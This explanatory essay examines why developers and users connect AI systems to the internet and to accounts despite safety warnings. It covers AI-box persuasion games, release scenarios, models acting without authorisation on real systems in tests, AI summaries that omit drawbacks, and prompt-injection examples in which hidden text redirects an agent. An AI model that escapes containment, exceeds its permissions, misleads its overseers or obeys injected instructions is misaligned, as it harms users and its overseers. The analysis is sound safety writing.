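# Why People Connect AI Systems to the Outside World Despite Safety Concerns

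## What does it mean to connect an AI system, and why was isolation once expected?

Connecting an AI system to the outside world means giving it a way to act beyond its own computer, such as access to the web, permission to run code, an email or payment account, or control of a device. Developers, businesses and private users now do this routinely, including companies that publish warnings about the dangers of their own models. Earlier discussions of AI risk often started from the expectation that dangerous systems would be isolated. Sceptics used to object that nobody would be foolish enough to give a dangerous AI much freedom, and that any sensible builder would keep it in a physical and digital box and let it talk only to trained, suspicious gatekeepers.

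In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, answer the title question with "They won't." Fifteen years ago, their answer was that isolation was easy but made an AI useless. They now write that AI companies go to great lengths to connect their systems to the internet and let them run arbitrary code, and that smaller developers connect each new model to every tool they can find. This description of the industry is broadly right, but it does not distinguish between several kinds of connection or between the groups of people who decide about them.

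### Containment and the degrees of connection

Containment means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever it tries to do. A model that stays off the internet only because its instructions forbid it is not contained. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set out a similar standard in October 2026. In a statement quoted in EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*, it committed to enforcing its boundaries "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a file system, whereas a simple chatbot gives an answer and stops.

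AI systems are usually contained in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from having any outside effect. Most sandboxes are software running on machines that do have network links, so their security depends on how well they are written and configured. An air gap is stricter because it physically separates a computer from every outside network, but it is also expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving the research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that he also doubted the safety gain would justify the burden for a company that did it alone.

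In October 2026, OpenAI announced an arrangement that falls between an air gap and an open connection. It had already removed its most advanced models' access to live websites and services during training and given them stored copies of web pages instead. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some of its monitoring and testing still needs outside connections.

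How much a connection matters depends on what passes through it. The least connected systems in everyday use only give text answers. If someone asks a chatbot how to get a wine stain out of a tablecloth, that person decides whether to try the suggestion and carries it out. But even text can give an AI influence over the world. Yudkowsky and his colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary employee called Alice, the only human allowed to talk to a very capable AI. If Alice carries out its designs without fully understanding them, the AI can already act on the world through her.

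Web search goes a step further. If a traveller asks when the last train leaves, the system looks up the timetable. It also sends something out with every request for a web page. In 2002, Yudkowsky was already listing supposedly "input-only" internet access among the things a real AI could obviously use to escape.

Running code is harder to classify because what the code can access depends on where it runs. Suppose a user uploads a year of bank statements and asks for a chart of the household's spending, and the system writes and runs a short program to make it. The program can access almost nothing in a sandbox with no network, but on the user's own laptop it may be able to access everything the user can.

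A system that acts through a user's accounts also has the user's authority. Asked to move a dental appointment, it opens the calendar, picks a free hour and writes to the dentist in the user's name. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, which browse and use apps on a customer's behalf. The last degree of connection is unattended work, where nobody is watching when the system acts. For example, a customer might tell an agent to watch air fares for a month and buy a ticket when the price drops below a set amount, then forget about it.

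At the higher of these degrees, more tends to happen before a person can check it, but the potential damage is not always greater. An unattended program with no accounts can do less damage than a closely watched one that has the login to a company's payroll.

### Who decides

A model meets the outside world in training, in testing and as a released product, and different people control its connections each time.

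During training, when a developer shapes a model's behaviour on practice tasks, the developer's own staff decide whether to connect it, and that can be many people. An OpenAI security engineer, whose posts InfoCom summarised, said that thousands of researchers build, alter and test the environments in which the company's models train, and that these environments need many different tools and resources. The engineer was replying to the five or ten comments under nearly every post that told OpenAI to simply unplug its models.

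*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* states that AI systems have no internet access while they train. That was not true by mid-2026, at least at OpenAI. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that after a security incident in July, the company paused work on research-cluster runs that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet.

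When an AI system is tested, someone other than its developer often decides whether to connect it to the internet. In two sets of cybersecurity tests in 2026, models from the developer Anthropic acted without authorisation on real computer systems, but they got online in different ways. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models in one set got online through a misconfiguration, a setting that leaves a system more exposed than its operators intended, in an outside company's test environment. In the other set, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, someone had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic has since restricted live internet access in all its internal evaluations, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

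With a released product, the developer chooses which connections to offer and the customer chooses which to switch on. OpenAI's decision to train its models offline did not affect those choices. The company judged the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluation, and it built its stored copy of the web partly so that models could practise the skills that agents such as Dots need, as Engadget reported. A model can therefore learn to browse without touching a real website, and customers can later use it on the live web.

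### The AI-box wagers

Participants in the early debate left out most of these distinctions. They imagined a single careful team communicating with a single sealed machine only by text, and asked whether the machine could persuade the team to let it out.

When people proposed sealing an AI in hardware with a single channel to its programmers, Yudkowsky replied that humans are not secure, and that a mind much faster and better than a human one would make its keeper want to release it. Some of them answered that they could just say no, so he offered them a bet. He would play the AI and they would play the gatekeeper in a private chat lasting at least two hours, and he would pay them if he failed to persuade them to let him out. Yudkowsky records two such games from 2002, and the gatekeeper let him out in both. He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March and David McFadzean for $20 in July.

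Yudkowsky wrote up the rules afterwards and reports having followed them in both games. They were fairly strict for the player acting as the AI, who could not offer real money, make real threats, or win by a trick, such as getting the gatekeeper to type the words that would release the AI in answer to some other question. The gatekeeper had to keep talking but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Neither side could reveal anything but the result unless both agreed. Yudkowsky's reason for the secrecy was that onlookers who knew the winning argument would say it would never have worked on them.

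The wagers showed that an ordinary human, typing, could persuade two people who had thought themselves immune to persuasion, and a far more capable mind would presumably do no worse. Beyond that they are weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal". Without a transcript, nobody can judge whether the winning argument would persuade a different gatekeeper, or whether it worked only because this was a game. The players were self-selected, and the gatekeepers had only about the price of a lunch at stake. The terms have also changed in retelling. A footnote to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* describes a gatekeeper who staked $20 against nothing and paid up, whereas under the 2002 terms the money was Yudkowsky's to lose.

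Yudkowsky later played three more games, after people began to offer him thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped. Carl Shulman, the researcher who was gatekeeper in the game Yudkowsky won, wrote that he had intended not to care about the money. Shulman doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to hold out. Five games are too few to settle anything, but the pattern suggests that a gatekeeper with something to lose is harder to persuade.

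Shulman accepted that the guardians of a truly dangerous AI would have far more to lose, which would give them real reasons to refuse to release it. But he added that the stakes would also give them real reasons to release it. This seems the most useful point to come out of the episode. A player in a chat room gains nothing by typing yes, while a company's gatekeeper may be holding back a profitable product or a lead over a rival. On that view, the AI would need little skill at persuasion to be released.

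Shulman still supported some form of isolation, as did most of the people he had discussed it with at MIRI (then called the Singularity Institute) and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of domains. They found confinement and "oracle AI", a system built only to answer questions, among the most promising proposals for the medium term.

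### Reasons for letting an AI out

Confinement of either kind assumes that the people in charge want to maintain it. Sotala (2016) noted in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that one cautious group may contain its AI successfully, but this helps little if another group later frees its own on purpose. In such a case, called voluntary release, people deliberately give an AI system freedom to act, so it doesn't need to escape. Sotala discussed several reasons why people might do this and added another in his book chapter on the subject, which he previewed in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*.

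Sotala lists economic benefit and competitive pressure first. Businesses automate whatever they can, and an AI that runs part of a company needs enough freedom to do so. Sotala expected fear of costly malfunctions to hold back large, established firms, while start-ups would be tempted to take the risk in order to overtake them. He did not expect the fear to be decisive. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software glitch, but financial companies continued to trust algorithms with enormous sums.

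Sotala later added criminal or terrorist intent as a reason, since the danger to others may not deter people with such aims. Other reasons are ethical or philosophical. Some people think it is wrong to confine a mind, and a designer might come to see an AI as something like a child, even while knowing that it cannot suffer. Builders may also free an AI because they are confident that it is too weak to do harm or that they have given it good values, and they may be right. Finally, a desperate person, such as someone close to death or on the losing side of a war, might free a dangerous AI for a small chance of rescue. Sotala, following the economist James Miller, considers this rational for anyone who puts their own survival first.

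Sotala also described how an AI could come to make a company's decisions without anyone releasing it. The company keeps the AI formally confined and uses it only as an adviser. Its advice has never been wrong, so no employee will risk a job by going against it, and after a while the managers are approving decisions that the AI has in effect made. Sotala gave several reasons to expect this. People may lack the time to check a recommendation, and he cited missile-defence systems whose operators had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. They may lack the confidence to overrule a system with a good record. Following its advice also protects them from blame, much as following procedure protects an official. In terms of the degrees described above, such an adviser gives only text answers. A list of its technical permissions would show almost no connection, so such lists are a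 poor measure of how much influence an AI has.

Sotala's five reasons for deliberately releasing an AI don't cover connection by mistake. In the tests that went wrong in an outside company's environment, no one had decided to put the models online. "Escape", the other route to freedom in his scheme, doesn't quite describe a model using a connection that its operators unknowingly left open. The five reasons also don't quite cover the UK institute's safety test, in which the connection was deliberate but its purpose was to find out what the model could do.

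Decisions to connect an AI system seldom rest on one motive. Live access during training was useful to OpenAI for teaching models to browse, a skill its products depend on. In August 2026, the company acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered most dangerous and had not extended it to every run that used tools, which suggests some confidence that the rest would cause no trouble. Such confidence makes people less reluctant to connect a system, but they still need a reason to do it, such as a product to ship or a rival to catch. These pressures can also lead to mistakes, since a team in a hurry has less time to check its settings.

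## Why is a connected AI system worth more than an isolated one?

An AI system is valuable to its owner only if it changes something outside itself, even if that is only what one reader believes. Yudkowsky and his colleagues base their case against boxing an AI, or isolating it from the world, on this fact. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* accepts that full isolation is possible, since a builder could bury the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them, but the buried machine would be useless. People who build advanced AI want it to cure cancer or invent new technology, so they have to let something out. Whatever they let out gives the AI some influence, and if they build its designs without understanding them, they cannot confirm that an invention does only what they asked for. Yudkowsky and his colleagues compare the task to inspecting a machine made by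 aliens who have a strong motive to trick the inspectors. They conclude that people who box an AI because they distrust its goals cannot make it both safe and useful.

The early steps are hard to dispute. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy quote, similarly argued that people must at least observe an AI sealed in a virtual world to get any use from it, and that some information then leaks out. The step from "some influence" to "no safety" is weaker because it treats influence as all or nothing, when an output can be very valuable and still have little direct influence.

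### Outputs that people can check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Factoring the product of two large prime numbers can take a computer an enormous amount of work, but anyone can confirm the answer with one multiplication. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, concedes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that an isolated system could safely answer some questions of this kind, a point he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Similarly, if an AI writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small separate program can check every step, so the mathematician doesn't have to trust the AI. The AI's only direct effect on the world is one file. A correct result could still be dangerous, for instance if it broke a common form of encryption, but people would have to use it first.

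Designs are harder to check than proofs. An engineer can check an AI's plan for a footbridge by calculating the loads herself, but a review of a new drug is less conclusive because nobody can calculate all of its effects on the body. Yampolskiy proposed limiting a confined AI to "safe questions", which a human could answer without its help. For example, a researcher with two possible cancer treatments might ask which to study first. In his view, the AI would only speed up a result that the researcher could have reached alone. That is roughly right if the researcher eventually studies both treatments, but if the money runs out after the first, the AI's answer will have determined which one was studied.

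Checking also depends on the people who do it. Branwen cites researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that an AI's summary of its own plan may leave out the drawback people would care about most. Branwen adds that users check less as they come to trust a system.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) offers a proof that no check for harmful programs can work in every case. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people. Take any program and write a new one that first runs it to the end and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if the original one finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any program will ever finish, but Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can do this, so no such checker can exist.

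This proof rules out a correct verdict on every possible program, but a cautious checker could still approve only what it can prove harmless and refuse everything else. Engineers already verify restricted kinds of software this way, and Alfonseca and colleagues give train scheduling as an example. They object that software restricted enough to verify could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. That may be true, but it makes their result an argument about a tradeoff, in which stricter checks block more useful work. The argument that a safe system would be useless is strongest for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds, because its most valuable outputs would be the ones people understand least. For weaker systems, many intermediate levels of restriction still allow useful work.

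### Why tools tend to become agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed staying on that middle ground with what he called "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, shows the best one, and lets the driver decide whether to take it. In his account, both tools and agents calculate which action would best achieve a goal, but a tool only reports the answer, while an agent carries it out. He expected that even a very capable AI could run as a tool, and that it would be extremely useful and much safer that way.

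In an essay replying to this proposal, Branwen argues that agents will win out because they do more for their users and because acting makes them better at learning.

Connecting an AI system has economic value partly because users want results, and advice is only a substitute. A traveller, for example, wants to reach her destination, not just to have good directions. Connection can also save time by removing human steps. When one step in a process gets faster, the slower steps take up more of the total time (Amdahl's law). Suppose an AI takes 50 minutes to draft a contract and a lawyer takes 10 minutes to approve it. Dropping the lawyer would cut the job from 60 minutes to 50, which is hardly worth the risk. If a newer AI drafts the contract in 5 minutes, dropping her would cut the job from 15 minutes to 5, so her employer has a much stronger reason to do without her approval even though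 her work hasn't changed.

Branwen's best example of the shrinking human contribution is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later players chose among moves the machine proposed. By about 2007, he writes, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

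Sotala and Yampolskiy expect the owners of a question-answering AI to feel the same temptation. Their example is high-frequency trading, in which algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, too quickly for a person to approve each trade. A firm can improve such an algorithm by making it faster or by letting it take in more kinds of information. Either change leaves less room for human review, so they expect financial firms to adopt most advances towards general AI quickly. They see a similar change in the armed forces, from soldiers "in the loop", who must order each attack, to soldiers "on the loop", who watch the weapon and step in if something goes wrong. They also describe robots that locate snipers and point them out to troops. If the soldiers trust the robot and fire where it points, their decision to fire is already little more than a formality, and arming the robot would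 remove it.

Trading clearly shows that speed can rule out human review, but it is weaker evidence that owners will let a general-purpose AI act freely. A trading firm that stops approving individual orders can still cap their size in software, and a trading algorithm can only trade. The pressure to remove human review also depends on the pace of the work. A board that takes three months to decide on a merger loses almost nothing by spending a day reviewing an AI's recommendation. Sotala and Yampolskiy list both corporate management and warfare as fields that autonomous systems could come to dominate, but the argument from speed applies much better to warfare.

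Branwen also claims that a system that can choose its own data needs less of it. For example, a model might have to find the temperature at which a material fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. It would need on the order of a thousand tests if the temperatures were chosen at random. If it can choose each temperature, it needs only ten, because it can start at 500 degrees and halve the remaining range with each test. Experiments also produce data that no existing collection contains. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in records of human games. It became superhuman only by playing against itself and reaching positions that no human had recorded.

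Branwen also argues that an agent with enough experience to learn when acting is unhelpful should do at least as well as a tool, because it can always decline to act. He admits that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

Most of Branwen's examples need no connection to the outside world. AlphaGo played against itself inside a computer, and a model can choose which stored photographs to study next without going online. Systems can also gain abilities without acting at all. Branwen himself was struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, could imitate agents after only learning to predict stored text. His argument about learning therefore supports giving a system choices during training, but it supports outside access only where a simulation is poor. This is the case for a chemistry laboratory, a company's accounts department and the web,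 because they lack the few exact rules that let a computer reproduce Go perfectly.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short companion argument, describes how a tool AI's own advice can lead its owner to turn it into an agent. The owner asks the AI for the cheapest realistic way to reach a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may do the work better and at lower cost than anything else the owner has, so the best plan may be to let the AI do the job. This advice involves no trickery and may well be correct, which makes it harder for the owner to refuse.

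### What live access adds in training and testing

The web is hard to simulate because it responds to its visitors. A stored copy of a shop's website shows a product page as it looked on one day. It cannot reject an expired card, report that the last pair of shoes has just sold, or log the customer out halfway through the order. A shopping agent has to cope with all of these. Branwen's explanation of why models trained on human records are often brittle also applies here. People avoid the worst mistakes, so the records contain few examples of them, and the model never learns to recover. A developer can build some of these problems into an artificial shop, but only the ones its staff think of.

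A company that wants to know whether its agent can book a flight learns most by letting it try on a real airline's site. Safety testers also want realistic conditions, because a model may behave well in a mock-up and then badly in a situation its designers left out. But a test on the live internet exposes outsiders to the failures it is meant to find, as happened in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests.

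OpenAI's switch to stored web pages suggests that live access is worth less in training than the company's earlier practice implied. Such a decision should depend on how much live access adds over the best substitute, which can be very little if the substitute is good.

### The decision as a calculation

A simple model shows how a developer could weigh such a choice. Let B be the developer's gain from connecting a system, compared with leaving it disconnected. Let p be the probability that the connection leads to a serious accident, and H the total harm the accident would do to everyone. The developer bears only a share of that harm, a, through lost customers, repairs and legal costs. If it considers only its own interests, it connects the system when

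B > a × p × H.

Suppose connecting an AI system is worth $50 million to its developer but has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion in harm, 10% of which the developer would bear. The expected harm is $200 million, and the developer's share is $20 million. The developer therefore expects to gain $30 million and connects the system. The other $180 million of expected harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who decides. If only the developer gains, society as a whole can expect to lose $150 million.

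Other people usually do gain. Users may save time or money beyond what they pay for the product, and a full account has to include those savings. If they exceed $150 million, connecting the system is right for society too, as the last column shows for savings of $200 million.

| In millions of dollars | Developer alone | Society, no gains to users | Society, users gain 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 50 | 50 | 250 |
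| Expected harm | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Balance | +30 | −150 | +50 |

In this model, greed is neither necessary nor sufficient for a bad decision, although people often use it to explain risky connections. The developer in the last column cares only about its own $30 million and still makes the choice that is best for everyone. A different developer might care only about the public but believe that the probability of an accident is 0.1% when it is actually 1%. It would calculate an expected harm of $20 million, connect the system for a gain of $50 million, and do as much damage as the selfish one. A selfish developer can also be too cautious. If its own gain were only $10 million, it would refuse to connect the system even if users would gain $300 million.

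The externality makes bad decisions more likely. With these numbers, the developer holds back only if the probability of an accident is above 2.5%. If users gain nothing, it would be better for society if the developer held back at any probability above 0.25%. The developer's threshold is ten times higher because it bears only a tenth of the harm. The gap would close if the developer bore all of the harm and also counted what users gain. Raising its share from 10% to more than 25% would change the decision in the original example, which is why proposals to change the incentives often involve liability.

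The model also helps explain partial disconnection. Suppose that training on stored web pages preserves $45 million of the $50 million gain and cuts the probability of an accident to 0.1%. The developer gives up $5 million but lowers its own expected cost from $20 million to $2 million, so even a selfish developer, who might ignore an appeal to conscience, would choose the stored pages.

In practice, a new kind of system has no long record of accidents from which to estimate p, and developers may disagree widely about H. The share a also tends to shrink as the harm grows, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion. If a company worth that much caused $100 trillion of harm, somewhat less than the world's yearly output, its owners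 could bear at most 2% of it.

Anthropic lists harm on that scale among the risks in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports the company's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The first of the 88 listed risks is that the models may misbehave, "including by taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed", according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The warnings show that Anthropic had thought about large harms to outsiders and went on selling agents, but they don't reveal how likely it considers those harms, because companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of.

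### What agents earn

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works directly on a customer's code and has been on general sale since May 2025. When Anthropic (2026) announced a funding round in February 2026, it reported that Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, out of $14 billion for the whole company. Claude Code's rate had more than doubled since the start of the year, and businesses accounted for over half of its revenue.

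Anthropic's total revenue rose to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, from $787 million a year earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Firm Anthropic Files for IPO Following Sharp Revenue Growth Surge*. The company attributed the growth partly to Claude Code and to Claude Cowork, which does similar work for office staff. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion. OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year by August, about double the rate at the end of 2025. Unnamed people familiar with the company attributed part of the recent growth to its coding software, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*, which also mentions subscriptions and advertising.

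Charging by usage also gives AI developers a reason, apart from customer demand, to offer long, unattended tasks. A developer paid this way earns more when a system works through fifty steps on its own than when it answers one question. Reuters reported that about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 revenue came from customers who paid according to how much they used its models. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a MIRI article on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the simpler explanation that AI companies build agents because users want them and it makes business sense.

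Agents are also valuable to the companies that make them. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Every month since April, the company's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded its staff costs, excluding pay in shares. List prices overstate what this use costs Anthropic and don't measure what the company gains from it, but the comparison gives an idea of how much work Anthropic now hands to its agents.

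These sums are much larger than the invented $50 million. If B were $2.5 billion and the other numbers stayed the same, the developer would connect the system even if an accident were certain, because its share of the harm would be only $2 billion. This calculation overstates the incentive, since revenue is not profit. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Growth may also slow. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is close to saturation.

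The figures also don't measure what live internet access is worth. A programming agent needs to read files and run code, and it can do much of that in a sandbox holding a copy of the customer's project. Customers would probably still pay some of the $2.5 billion if the systems were much more tightly contained. The revenue is good evidence that customers pay for systems that act, but weaker evidence that they need those systems to have unrestricted access.

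### Who pays for disconnected AI

Some customers pay specifically for AI without outside access. In June 2026 the software company Palantir began offering US government agencies an air-gapped system that runs models from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters, so agencies can train them further on their own data and keep the result, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*. In India the telecoms company Airtel sells defence and government bodies a version of Google's cloud that works without an internet connection. Its uses include translating, analysing documents and searching audio and video recordings, according to TelecomTalk's *Airtel’s Air-Gapped Cloud Lets Organisations Run AI Without Internet Connectivity*. Intelligence teams already run language models on classified material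 in air-gapped systems, according to a salesman for the data company Cloudera in ExecutiveBiz's *Cloudera's Rob Gilman on Private AI, Airgapped Environments*.

An isolated AI can still be useful. An analyst who needs ten thousand intercepted documents translated gets most of the benefit without connecting the AI to anything, because the documents are already on the isolated system and she reads the results herself. She is the AI's channel to the outside world, as Alice was in the thought experiment, but here a second translator can check the translations.

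Isolated customers have fewer models to choose from and more engineering to do. BigBear.ai sells the US military a device that works with or without a network. With a connection, operators can use models in the cloud, but without one they have only the models stored locally (ExecutiveBiz, *BigBear.ai Expands DOW GenAI Platform, Sunsets Ask Sage*). Galpin-Swan (2026), in *Disconnected AI, more than just GPUs and open models*, writes that large cloud providers supply monitoring, security controls and many other services around a model. A disconnected customer has to build all of these inside its own boundary, or it may end up with a model that runs but falls short of what users now expect. Galpin-Swan works for DXC Technology, which sells this kind of engineering and so has an interest in describing it as difficult, but disconnected customers do lack these services.

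Suppliers sell these systems mainly to keep secrets in, and containing the AI is largely a by-product. An air gap doesn't limit what a model may do on the customer's own network, where it could still delete files or mislead the people who rely on it. The need for secrecy also explains why these customers accept the drawbacks of isolation. A defence ministry bears a large share of the harm itself if its war plans leak, whereas a developer that connects an agent to the public internet can expect strangers to bear most of the harm if something goes wrong.

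## Why do users and businesses give AI agents access to their accounts and computers?

OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in March 2023, and within weeks people were connecting it to outside tools. The company announced plugins that let ChatGPT search the web, run code and use other firms' services, such as travel booking. Independent programmers went further with Auto-GPT, free software that took a goal from its user, had GPT-4 break it into steps, and then tried to carry them out. It often got stuck repeating steps and finished little. Many people installed it anyway, so curiosity was evidently enough reason to connect an AI system that could not yet do much for them.

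By 2025 the offer was more practical. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested asking the new product to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. A customer who tries this sees the benefit as soon as the groceries arrive, but the risk is much harder to see. Suppose an agent saves each user 20 minutes a day, and one user in a thousand suffers a serious loss each year, such as a stolen bank login. After a year, the other 999 have each saved about 120 hours without any trouble, and they can't tell from their own experience whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a million. If the agent had ten million users, though, ten thousand would have suffered a serious loss.

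### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is a free agent that people install on their own machines and connect to their own apps. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* reports that its use grew rapidly in late January 2026. By 31 January, the internet-scanning company Censys had found more than 21,000 copies that anyone online could reach. The security firm SecurityScorecard soon counted 40,214, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. On 12 February the count passed 135,000, according to *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026). Counts earlier that day were much lower, so some of the increase probably came from more thorough scanning. These figures also leave out everyone who had set the software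 up safely.

A stranger who reached one of these agents could use whatever its owner had connected to it. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, describes a researcher who found hundreds of open control panels and, through them, credentials for the connected apps. SecurityScorecard judged 63% of the installations it observed to be vulnerable and, according to Constantinescu, partly blamed "convenience-first defaults". Such defaults suit users who want the agent working quickly, and nothing visibly goes wrong if they never change them.

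SiliconANGLE (2026) lists individuals, developers and enterprises among OpenClaw's users. Researchers at the network company Cisco warned of reports that OpenClaw had leaked passwords and access keys. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw security 101* (2026) called it extremely risky to run the software with default settings on a machine that held sensitive data, and noted that the project had no dedicated security team. Adversa offers its own security tool for OpenClaw, so it has some interest in raising alarm.

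There is much less evidence of actual damage. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the 40,214 exposed copies, or about 1.4%, to earlier breaches. This suggests that attackers had already broken into some of those environments, but not that they got in through OpenClaw. A serious flaw in the software came to light in February, but the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* said that there was no confirmed widespread exploitation and that a fix was already available. The episode is therefore strong evidence that people will connect an agent without securing it, but it provides little evidence of how often this harms them.

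### Dots and Muse

In September 2026 two of the largest technology companies began offering personal agents to the public. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched Muse on 8 September, and OpenAI announced Dots three weeks later. Both companies run each customer's agent on a separate cloud computer, so users no longer have to secure a machine themselves.

Meta's Muse can browse the web, fill in forms, manage email and calendars, book travel and shop, according to NDTV Profit's *Zuckerberg Says Meta's New Muse Wearables Bring 'Personal Superintelligence' Within Reach* (2026). Meta vice-president Tarek Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, writes that Muse is most useful once people connect it to their email and to other systems such as a car or a home. OpenAI's Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps and sign in to websites with saved passwords, which the AI model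 never sees. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* says Dots, like its rivals, works best with broad access to a person's data, apps and accounts. Cautious users who limit this access therefore get a worse product, and they notice the difference straight away.

More than 10 million people started using Muse in its first weeks, although Meta offered it only in the United States and Canada, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports that about a quarter of users use it every day. Shopping is the most common use. Muse connects to bank accounts through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said Plaid had told Meta that it had never seen comparable activity from any other service. ChatGPT also uses Plaid to connect to more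 than 12,000 financial institutions, according to Gulf News' *Users can track spending, subscriptions and investments inside ChatGPT*.

OpenAI's personal agents, Dots, at first required a $100-a-month subscription. OpenAI extended them to $20 subscribers in December and opened them to customers in the UK and much of Europe, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. A subscriber's first Dot costs nothing extra, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*.

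Users may connect their accounts because they trust an agent's security, or because the agent can't do what they want without access. Cadena 3's *Muse de Meta supera los 10 millones de usuarios* reports Zuckerberg saying that people's readiness to connect their email and calendars showed trust in Muse's security. But anyone who wants an agent to rearrange their appointments has to connect a calendar, whether or not they trust the security, and few users can judge it. Some may not remember granting the access. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* warns that a Dot can use apps its owner connected to ChatGPT earlier, so a person who once linked an inbox to let a chatbot find an old receipt may now have an always-on agent with access to that inbox.

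### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

The best-known danger of such access is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI system reads and may follow. This can work because a language model receives both its owner's request and the material it is working on as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

Cyber Security 360's *Prompt injection e Agenti AI* gives a fairly harmless example of prompt injection. Someone asks an AI assistant to find apartments that meet certain criteria. One advertiser's listing contains an instruction, invisible to people but readable by the AI, to recommend that apartment. The assistant puts the apartment at the top of its list even though it doesn't meet the criteria, and the user wastes an afternoon on a viewing. A hidden instruction in an email could instead direct an agent to find bank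 statements and send them to a stranger.

Simon Willison, a British programmer, coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them greatly reduces the danger. An agent without private data has nothing to leak, and one that reads only what its owner writes cannot receive instructions from strangers. An agent with no way to send data out may still be misled, but it cannot leak private data.

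An ordinary email account supplies all three parts of the trifecta, because the inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the account can send messages. Email is probably the most useful connection for a personal assistant, and a user who makes it has created the trifecta without choosing anything that looks dangerous. The trifecta describes only the risk of data theft. An agent that cannot send anything out could still delete files because of a hidden instruction.

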